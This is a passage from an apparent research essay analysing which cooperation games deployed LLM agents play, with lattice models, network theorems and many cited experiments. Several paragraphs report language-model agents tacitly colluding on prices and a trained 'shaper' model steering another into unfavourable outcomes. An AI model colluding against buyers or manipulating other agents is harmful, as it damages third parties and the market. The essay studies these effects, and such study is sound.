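An agent with readable code can be judged before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. For example, a program could cooperate only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. The researchers also asked language models to read 239 strategies for the repeated game and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperator for ten rounds. The best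 model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. This approach requires owners to let the published program make the decision, so publishing the code around a language model is not enough if the model can still decide otherwise.

Contracts and mediators need enforcement as well. A promise to pay 3 points changes nothing if the defector can refuse to pay. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* describes contracts that range from notes on a napkin to code that computes the outcome when someone runs it. Code can transfer a deposit automatically, but someone still has to establish whether a supplier's agent, for example, shared accurate data. Firms that distrust each other must also accept the same mediator.

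An effective rule can also sustain harmful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate with each other at the expense of everyone else. For example, if the agents set prices for competing sellers, the same trigger strategy that protects data sharing could protect a cartel.

### What the graph can supply

Defenders of the graph can reply that it provides some of these conditions without any added mechanism, because an agent with a few stable partners meets them often, recognises them and can see what they do. *CoopEval* supports this, since cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 77 percent with a fixed partner and about 40 percent when partners changed every round, even though players could see the new partner's record. People also cooperated more with fixed neighbours in the experiments of Rand and colleagues.

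The value of having few partners is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent meets one of *m* partners at random in each round, can treat each differently, and faces retaliation only from a partner it has wronged. Only one in *m* of its later rounds is with that partner, so defecting still gains 2 points but costs 2 in far fewer rounds. Cooperation now requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *m*, or δ ≥ *m*/(*m* + 1):

| Partners | Required continuation probability |
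|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

How often the agent meets each partner is what matters here. On the lattice, a player meets all its neighbours in every round, so having more neighbours doesn't raise the threshold.

The graph can also determine who hears about a defection. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) considers players who can observe and talk to only their neighbours. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones. Benso proves that one holds exactly when the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any single player leaves the others connected. The lattice has this property. A star does not, because all news between the outer players passes through the central player, who could suppress or distort it. Cooperation may still be possible on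 a star in particular games, but there is no general guarantee that it is. A marketplace that carries all messages between its traders' agents would be in the same position as the central player.

Punishment can be hard to target when neighbours are fixed, though. *Collaboration in Social Networks* (2011) models repeated play on a fixed network in which each player contributes to all its neighbours or to none, so a player can't punish one neighbour without hurting the rest. Nobody contributes if the game is played once, but repetition makes many other outcomes possible. If everyone on the eight-neighbour lattice followed a grim trigger, one player's defection would make its eight neighbours defect in the next round and their neighbours in the round after. On a grid of 100 by 100, all 10,000 players would be defecting within 50 rounds. Retaliation that ends after a few rounds, or that targets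 only the offender, would do less damage.

The two views are compatible when the graph helps by making the same partners meet repeatedly or by spreading news about them. An agent that deals with the same four suppliers every day may not need a public reputation system, but one that meets thousands of strangers probably does. In that case, reliable gossip or enforceable contracts can make up for a graph that offers neither repetition nor monitoring. The views conflict over whether a graph can protect cooperation without repetition, reputation or contracts, which depends on the game and the update rule.

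## Which game deployed agents play, and whether they treat all neighbours alike

Without repetition, reputation or contracts, best responders sustain some cooperation in the snowdrift game but none in the prisoner's dilemma. The lattice result can therefore apply to deployed agents only if they are playing a snowdrift game. It also requires each agent to take the same action towards all its neighbours, which software agents often don't have to do.

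### Classifying a deployment

Two questions about an agent's owner are enough to classify a deployment. Does the owner gain if the agent defects on a counterpart that cooperates? If so, T − R is positive. And does the owner gain if the agent cooperates with a counterpart that defects? If so, S − P is positive. As long as both owners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the answers identify the game:

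| | S − P positive | S − P negative |
|---|---|---|
| **T − R positive** | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **T − R negative** | Harmony game | Stag hunt |

The three cases below use illustrative numbers.

Suppose two rival firms build on the same software library. A security audit is worth 10 to each firm, whoever does it, and costs 4, which their agents split if both take part. This is a snowdrift game with *r* = 0.25. If the audit costs 12, a firm that pays for it alone loses 2, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

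Rivalry can have the same effect as a higher cost. Suppose the audit costs 4 again, but each firm loses *k* units for every unit the other gains, perhaps through lost customers. Auditing alone is now worth 6 − 10*k*, because the rival gains 10 from it. At *k* = 0.5 the firms are still in a snowdrift game, but *r* has risen to 0.75. Above *k* = 0.6 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game an owner is in may therefore depend on whether they mainly want to stay ahead of a competitor or to have a safe library.

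In the second case, two agents share a rate-limited service that completes ten jobs a minute. If both hold back, each gets five jobs done. If only one floods the service with requests, it gets eight done and the other gets two. If both flood it, the service may spend most of its capacity rejecting requests, so that each agent gets only one job done. An agent then does better to hold back when the other floods, and the game is a snowdrift game. If the service is more robust and each agent gets three jobs done when both flood, an agent does better to flood whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Making the service more robust can thus remove the reason to hold back. With a quota of five jobs per agent, neither would gain by flooding.

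The job queue in Anthropic's experiment rejected nearly all requests, so P was presumably very low there, as it is for the fragile service.

The third case is a common protocol. An agent that adopts it loses 2 but gains 10 if its counterpart has adopted it too. An agent that keeps its old connection gets 1 either way. This is a stag hunt, and adopting is the better choice if more than 30 percent of an agent's counterparts adopt. If the gain is only 5, the required share is 60 percent, and best-responding agents on a lattice would tend to keep their old connections. Real agents may face a messier choice, since PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects that no single protocol will win in agent commerce.

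| Case | T | R | S | P | T − R | S − P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit costing 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Snowdrift game |
| Audit costing 12 | 10 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Fragile service | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Snowdrift game |
| Sturdy service | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Common protocol | 1 | 8 | −2 | 1 | −7 | −3 | Stag hunt |

Economists would call the cheap audits strategic substitutes and the protocol a strategic complement. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (2025) explains that when one agent chooses an action, the action becomes less appealing to others if it is a substitute and more appealing if it is a complement.

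### Evidence from market games

Payoffs are easiest to establish in simulated markets, where the researchers set them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents running on Gemini Pro in two such markets. In one, two firms each choose a quantity *x* and earn *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* is the combined quantity. Each firm earns 25 if both choose 5, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither can gain by changing only its own quantity. Their combined earnings are highest if both choose 3.75, when each earns about 28.1.

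A firm that chooses a quantity of 5 while the other chooses 3.75 earns 31.25 and leaves the other with 23.4, so the choice between 3.75 and 5 is a prisoner's dilemma. If the larger quantity is 6 instead of 5, the payoffs are T = 31.5, R ≈ 28.1, S ≈ 19.7 and P = 18, which make a snowdrift game with *r* = 2/3. The same market can therefore be classed as either game, depending on which two quantities the analyst compares. Best responders who could choose any quantity would converge on 5 each, so they would not sustain cooperation even if the analyst's comparison gave a snowdrift game.

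In the other market, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, much like the users of the rate-limited service. Two agents who each value the whole capacity at 2 face another prisoner's dilemma when they choose between the equilibrium bid of 0.5 and a lower bid of 0.1. They earn 0.5 each if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 each if both bid 0.1. If only one bids 0.1, it earns 0.23 and the other earns 1.17.

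When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium in both markets. When told only to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their actions only slowly. They reached the best joint outcome in the bidding game after receiving a prompt that explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to match low bids and punish high ones. In the quantity game, two agents cut their quantities from 5 each to 3.75 each within five rounds. But near the end of one run, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 and then to 5.25. Agents also went back to best responses when one firm valued the good much more than the other.

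Cooperation in the bidding game is weak evidence of what agents would do by default, because the prompt gave such detailed advice. The pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is more informative, because its prompt mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. Four firms posted prices for 200 rounds and could not exchange messages. Each firm earns 0.20 if all four charge the price that maximises joint profit, but a firm that undercuts the other three by charging 1.50 earns 0.34. By Lee's demand formula, each firm earns 0.12 if all four charge 1.50, and a firm that alone keeps its price high earns 0.04. This game is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma.

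When the same model ran all four firms, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the level that maximises joint profit. Each was its provider's cheapest model, run with reasoning off or at its minimum. The models' results differed widely even though the payoffs were the same, so the class of game poorly predicts what a particular model will do.

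The software around the model also affects how agents compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that posted a price every round and saw the full record of past prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices.

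Rescaling a game's payoffs can change how language models play it, although game theorists rescale payoffs freely. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, for example, divides all the snowdrift payoffs by *b*. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had copies of five commercial models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models. With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative.

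### Records from real marketplaces

There appear to be no payoff data from real agent marketplaces, and most of the available data are counts of payments. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted over 138 million payments on the Base blockchain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments there and found that about 85 percent were fictitious or stayed within a cluster of linked accounts. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covers 11.64 million payments, with the payer, recipient and amount of each. A payment record shows what a buyer paid, but not what the purchase was worth or what either side would have earned by acting differently. Without that information, we cannot calculate either T − R or S − P.

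Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, is the closest thing to a measurement. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers knew the sellers' minimum prices and ran the same market four times, but they varied the model between runs, not whether an agent cooperated. Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but these agents did not earn significantly more once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. This suggests that aggressive bargaining may gain an agent little, but the participants chose their own instructions, and hard bargaining is not quite the same as defecting.

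### A separate action for each partner

Agents in Project Deal negotiated each sale separately, so they could be generous to one buyer and hold firm with the next. Agents in Qiu (2025), *NetworkGames*, also choose an action for each neighbour in every round. Players in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' model must take the same action towards all their neighbours, and letting them choose separately changes the result completely.

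An agent's payoff is still the sum over its links, but its action on one link no longer affects what it earns on the others. Each link is therefore a separate two-player snowdrift game. In the threshold rule, *n* is now 1, and the threshold of 1 − *r* lies between 0 and 1 for every *r* between 0 and 1. An agent thus cooperates with a partner that defects and defects on one that cooperates. If agents revise one at a time, a link can start in three ways:

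```
D–D   the first to revise cooperates     →  one cooperator
C–C   the first to revise defects        →  one cooperator
C–D   neither gains by switching         →  one cooperator
```

Every link ends up with exactly one cooperator, so half of all actions are cooperative. This is true at every *r* between 0 and 1, whether the network is a lattice, a star or a complete graph. The level of cooperation no longer changes in steps or depends on the number of neighbours.

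| Temptation *r* | Well-mixed share | One action for all 8 neighbours | Separate action for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | About 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | About 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.5 |

Separate actions reduce cooperation when the temptation is weak and increase it when the temptation is strong. They also raise the total payoff, because every road gets cleared. At *r* = 0.95 and *b* = 1, the average player with eight neighbours earns about 4.1, as much as if everyone cooperated. With a single action, the average in the resting patterns is between 0.9 and 2.1.

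The burden can still fall unevenly. Suppose everyone starts by defecting and each agent revises all its links on its turn. Each agent will then cooperate with the neighbours that have yet to move and defect on those that have already moved. With eight neighbours and a random order, it is equally likely to cooperate with any number of them from zero to eight. Its payoff therefore ranges from 0.2, if it moves before all its neighbours, to 8, if it moves after them all, so owners would have a reason to make their agents slow.

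The same change removes the lattice effect in the stag hunt. Each pair settles on matching actions, and cooperation cannot spread from one pair to the next. In the earlier example with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, a lattice that started with a third of players cooperating ended with everyone cooperating. If players instead choose a separate action for each neighbour, and a third of those actions start as cooperative, on average only a third of links end in mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, every link ends in mutual defection.

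These results assume that an agent's links do not draw on the same limited resources. If helping one partner uses up computing time that another needs, the agent again has to weigh its links against each other.

Researchers have mostly studied players who choose a separate action for each neighbour in prisoner's dilemma models based on imitation, where the results are less clear-cut. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games*, Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2020) let players update one link at a time by copying the action their highest-earning neighbour had used against them. Cooperation dominated when the ratio of its benefit to its cost was high enough, and defection dominated when the ratio was below the average number of links per player. Between these conditions, the network could keep switching between the two. In *Interactive diversity promotes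 the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Su et al. (2016) derived a condition under which choosing separate actions helps cooperation more than taking the same action towards all neighbours. *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010) finds that some cooperation survives even without a network when players can treat opponents differently.

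### Where one action has to serve for everyone

Some deployments force an agent to take the same action toward every neighbour. A public price is the clearest example, because a firm that posts one cannot raise it for one rival and undercut another. Ling and colleagues report that small fixed prices are the norm on x402, the payment protocol they studied, and that hardly anyone uses its variable-pricing option.

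A shared configuration has the same effect. An agent that polls a service less often frees capacity for all the other users and cannot reserve it for those who do the same. A published audit helps every firm that uses the library, although an agent could send its findings privately to chosen partners instead. Adopting a protocol is also mostly a single decision, because an agent has to install it only once, but the agent can still refuse to use it with a particular partner.

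Actions like these often affect far more than four or eight others. If 1,000 agents share a service and each affects all the rest, the guaranteed minimum of one cooperator in *n* + 1 players is a single agent. That may be enough when the task is auditing a library for 1,000 users, but one agent's restraint will not save an overloaded service. Public prices have a different problem, because the pricing game above is a prisoner's dilemma. The lattice model fits best where an agent uses the same setting with a few partners and still benefits from doing the work alone. An agent that keeps a shared parts catalogue accurate for itself and the four firms it trades with might meet both conditions.

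## Whether AI agents best-respond

An agent that maintains one catalogue for itself and four trading partners still fits the lattice model only if it updates as the model's players do, by choosing the best reply to its neighbours' last actions. A deployed agent's behaviour can change in two ways. The agent can react to its partners' actions, which appear in its context, or its owner can rewrite its instructions, retrain the model or switch to a different one. The agent's reactions take seconds and might amount to best response. Owners' changes take days or months, and an owner who switches to whatever works for a competitor is imitating rather than best-responding.

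### Telling a best responder from a habitual defector

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence of how an agent updates its strategy, because a best responder always defects and so does an agent that defects out of habit. The snowdrift game distinguishes the two types of agent, because a best responder starts cooperating when its partner defects and a habitual defector does not.

Rules other than myopic best response also respond to incentives. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares language models' choices with two such rules. Under fictitious play, an agent predicts its partner's next action from how often the partner has taken each action recently, and best-responds to that prediction. Under reinforcement learning, it favours whichever of its own actions has brought the best payoffs in recent memory.

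Suppose two agents play the snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. In the first four rounds, one agent cooperated twice and then defected twice, while its partner defected three times and then cooperated.

| Rule | Payoff it expects from defecting | Payoff it expects from cooperating | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best response | 5 | 3 | Defect |
| Fictitious play | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 | Cooperate |
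| Reinforcement learning | (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | Defect |

Universal defection cannot last under fictitious play, because an agent that has seen only defection expects more of it, and its best response is to cooperate. The argument for some cooperation on the lattice therefore doesn't require agents to remember exactly one round. Reinforcement learning is less reliable at ending universal defection, because an agent that has stopped trying cooperation may never learn that cooperating would be better for it.

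### Five models beside scripted partners

The most direct test of best response is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose the kind of model that owners might plausibly run in large numbers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.6 Luna. The Qwen and Grok versions they used do not reason before answering.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability *p*.

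This game shares features with those above, but it is neither a snowdrift game nor a prisoner's dilemma. A player has no reason to contribute if the others already cover the target, as in the snowdrift game, or if they contribute nothing, as in the stag hunt. If five partners each contribute 20, a player that also contributes 20 is certain to keep 20. A player that contributes nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 36 when the risk is 10 percent and 4 when it is 90 percent. The best response therefore switches from 0 to 20 when the risk rises above 50 percent.

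Huynh and colleagues had one model play each game with five scripted partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group average. They computed the best response by checking every possible sequence of the model's ten moves. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimum was to contribute the fair share of 20. Under the game's rules, the fair share was a best response in 300 of the games. In the other 700, the best response was to contribute nothing, and no model did so.

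That count is a little harsh, because the models weren't told that their partners were following a script, and an agent might reasonably contribute at first to see how the others react. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. If five partners give nothing and the model gives 2 units per round, the pool holds 12 units after six rounds, and even maximum contributions from everyone would then raise it only to 108. The next table shows the average number of units each model contributed before and after that point.

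| Model | Before, partners give 0 | After, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 19.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 17.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| GPT | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | 13.6 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude | 7.7 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 1.1 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT almost entirely stopped paying once it was pointless, but Qwen and Grok did not. The prompt left out the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted payments when partners were generous.

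The models' contributions depended much more on their partners than on risk. With partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen contributed. Risk explained at most 5 percent, even counting effects that appeared only with some partners. If the models were exact best responders, risk would explain half of the variation.

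Some of these reactions were the kind that the snowdrift game rewards. Grok habitually contributed too much, and when Huynh and colleagues put different models in the same group, Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed less as the number of Grok players rose. GPT gave 10.5 units instead of its usual 20 when it played with five Grok players. But their game never puts a model in the position that matters most on the lattice, where it would gain by cooperating even though nobody else does.

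### Paying to prevent nothing

In other games, six copies of one model played together at risks from 0 to 100 percent. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent.

Fear of losing everything could explain why a model pays 20 units to remove a risk of 10 percent. It cannot explain paying at zero risk, where a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. All the models except GPT did so under the standard prompt, which called the pool a climate account and told the group that it must reach the target. The researchers also tried neutral wording, and neutral wording with an added statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. Average contributions per player were:

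| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
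| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Removing the moral language made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated the pointless payments by Claude and Gemini. Even then, only GPT paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

Most of these models contribute the fair share by default, largely regardless of the incentives. The prompt's two hints at an equal split did not cause this behaviour. When the researchers deleted them, Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed as much as before, and Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units.

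Ignorance does not seem to be the reason either. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing 2 in every round or contributing nothing had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game.

Each condition had only ten games, and five inexpensive models cannot represent all language models. Still, an owner who wants a model to best-respond cannot assume that it will infer the goal.

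### From beliefs to actions

To best-respond, an agent has to predict its partner's behaviour accurately and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested these steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the model repeatedly played an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained linear classifiers to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activations just before it moved. They also asked the model for its own estimate.

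Estimates read from the models' activations were usually more accurate than the ones the models stated, so the models carried information that their stated estimates left out. The estimates from the activations gave extra weight to the first and most recent observations, and over long interactions their updates drifted away from correct probabilistic updating. The weight on recent moves slightly resembles the lattice players' one-round memory, but those players give no extra weight to first impressions.

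Sobotka and colleagues calculate that the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95 percent of games by acting optimally on the decoded estimates. In the snowdrift game above, for example, an agent whose activations implied a 20 percent chance that its opponent would cooperate should itself cooperate, for an expected 1.4 points instead of 1 from defecting. The models often failed to make such choices, partly because they favoured particular action letters. Putting the decoded estimates into the prompt did not consistently help.

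The 95 percent figure is the share of games with room for improvement and does not measure how much the models lost. The prompt for the repeated games also required a single-letter answer, which makes arithmetic harder. An owner can let an agent work through the payoffs before it answers, or have ordinary software do so.

Kang accepts that language models do not reliably maximise expected payoffs, and treats them instead as "posterior samplers". In his model, an agent assigns a probability to each strategy its partner might be following, and updates these probabilities as play goes on. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and best-responds as if its partner were certain to be following it.

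Acting on one draw costs the agent something, but Kang shows that the cost has a limit. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent falls short of its best possible expected payoff by at most

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is 90 percent likely to be playing grim trigger and 10 percent likely to be always defecting. The limit is then 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. At 99 percent and 1 percent, it is about 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the agent's play approaches a best response to its partner's whole strategy, including how the partner would react to a defection later. Kang proves that if all agents do this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

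The proof requires that the partner's true strategy be on the list and that play rule out every candidate that would call for a different response. Both requirements are strong for an agent facing a competitor's software. The theorem also does not identify which equilibrium the agents reach, so it does not rule out permanent mutual defection.

The planners in Kang's experiments chose from a short list of possible partner strategies, and software around the model compared the plans for them. This reconciles his results with those of Sobotka and colleagues, because a model that is bad at turning its expectations into actions can still be part of an agent that best-responds if the surrounding software makes it compare payoffs.

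A planner in the snowdrift game may keep defecting because it predicts that a neighbour will start cooperating, so better planning does not make an agent more like the lattice players. Kang's one-step agents are closer to those players. Kang proves that if these agents learn to predict each other, they end up in an equilibrium of the single round, which for two agents in the snowdrift game means that one cooperates and the other defects. An owner who wanted the behaviour in the 2005 model would have to build agents similar to Kang's.

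A planner may also give up profit that a myopic best responder would take. When an agent matches its rival's quantity instead of choosing the best reply, Yao and colleagues call the lost profit the "cost of parity." In their market, the best reply to a quantity of 3.75 is 5.625, which earns about 31.6. Matching earns about 28.1, so it costs 3.5 in that round. An agent that expects retaliation for the larger quantity has good reason to accept that loss.

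### Why recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas

*CoopEval* found that all the newer models nearly always defected when they played a social dilemma once, which seems to conflict with these departures from best response. But it instructed every model to maximise its own points, much like the sentence that stopped Claude and Gemini from paying at zero risk. A model can also find the better action in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without predicting its partner's move, but may still fail in the snowdrift game, where the better action depends on that move.

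Without a stated goal of that kind, cooperation is common and depends heavily on the model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put 15 frontier models into high-stakes scenarios, and both players cooperated in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 77 percent of games of chicken (the snowdrift game). Two players who each give the best reply to the other's actual choice would never both cooperate in chicken. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates at random with probability 1 − *r*, so a joint rate of 77 percent requires an *r* of about 0.12. Mutual defection would have to be so bad that S − P is about seven times T − R.

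The scenarios attach catastrophic payoffs to mutual defection, so some of this cooperation may be a response to incentives. But models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to defect in chicken. That looks more like a general disposition than best-responding, since all best responders defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever they do in chicken.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports three patterns among 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Some models defect from the start, some cooperate until the last round and then defect, and some cooperate to the end. Only constant defection is consistent with myopic best response. Defecting only in the last round takes some foresight, and cooperating in that round brings no reward. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time and Google's 8 to 57 percent,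 although the payoffs were the same.

An agent's memory can affect its choices more than its payoffs do. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, however much history it saw. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 percent when it saw 80. A myopic best responder would have defected in all of these conditions. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) likewise finds that most models' choices did not change between two versions of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass.

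### Owners who retrain

Retraining can make a model best-respond when it did not do so before. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), pairs of small language models played 20-round games. After each game, both models updated their parameters to increase their own payoffs, treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. In chicken, each of ten training runs settled on one of the two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

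Best response predicts these outcomes for two players who take turns, and the models reached them without copying other players. The models also updated simultaneously without cycling endlessly as synchronous best responders can, presumably because training changes a model's choices gradually. So when competing owners retrain their agents on their own results, one agent in each pair can keep cooperating in the snowdrift game, but neither does in the prisoner's dilemma.

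An owner can also exploit a competitor's retraining. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper", a model that updates only after observing several of the other model's updates. It learned to steer the other model into outcomes that favoured the shaper, which in chicken means that the other model cooperates and the shaper doesn't.

### Owners who switch models

Huynh and colleagues also simulated owners who copy more successful competitors, using payoffs from 1,500 games in which two models played together. Each owner is compared with another chosen at random, and the more the other's model earned, the more likely the owner is to copy it. New models enter rarely, and the simulation gives the share of time that each model dominates in the long run.

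At moderate and high risk, the winner depended on the size of the population. With a single table of six agents, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to the others at its table. With 30 agents who met at random tables of six, selection favoured Gemini. The switch from Qwen to Gemini already appeared at seven or eight agents. At low risk, Qwen won at both six and 30 agents.

Qwen's habit of skipping the last round shows why. Suppose it contributes 2 units in each of nine rounds and then nothing, while five Gemini players contribute 20 each. The pool ends at 118, two units short. At a risk of 90 percent, the expected payoffs are:

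| Player | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 |
| Gemini at Qwen's table | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Gemini at a table without Qwen | 20 |

If this table is the whole population, Qwen earns the most and others copy it. In a larger population, Qwen also competes with Gemini players at tables it did not ruin. Selection within one table made groups less likely to reach the target. At a risk of 90 percent, they reached it in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers chose models at random.

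The result illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to which model to buy because the winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate. How often Qwen skipped the last round also varied widely with the prompt.

Local copying can protect cooperation only if neighbours play some of their games with different partners. In Nowak and May's model, a cooperator inside a cluster can earn more than a defector at its edge because the two have different partners. But players at one table share the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less always earns more.

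### Group size and group selection

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, kept the population at 512 users and varied the size of the groups in which their agents played. Three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction and turned them into code. In each generation, users compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy the more successful one's model and instruction. After 2,000 generations, the results were as follows, with welfare running from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best:

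| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, and its high earnings attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never be all collective. But group size also changes the incentives. In their public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets 2/*n* of it back in a group of *n*. The player therefore loses 0.5 units by contributing in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, which would favour selfish users even without the chance effect.

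This is compatible with Huynh and colleagues' finding that a larger population favoured the fair-share model. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the pool of agents for comparison but kept six at each table, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that shared an outcome. For competing owners, the best case would combine many small groups with comparisons across all of them.

Selection can favor cooperation when a game is repeated. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 1,000 rounds. In a population of 12 that started with equal numbers of each, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive strategies score poorly in matches this long. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, averaged about 1.1 points per round against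 cooperative ones, which earned 3 among themselves. Cooperation did worse when the researcher reversed 10 percent of actions at random. With these reversals and a population that started two-thirds aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test on models from four Chinese laboratories. When the strategies started in equal numbers under the basic prompt, aggressive ones took over in 1 percent of runs with Qwen3-Max and 9 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same model translated all the strategies into code this time, so differences in coding ability do not explain the gap. The choice of translator still affected other results, with cooperative strategies coming first in 6 of 12 combinations with one translator and 9 of 12 with another.

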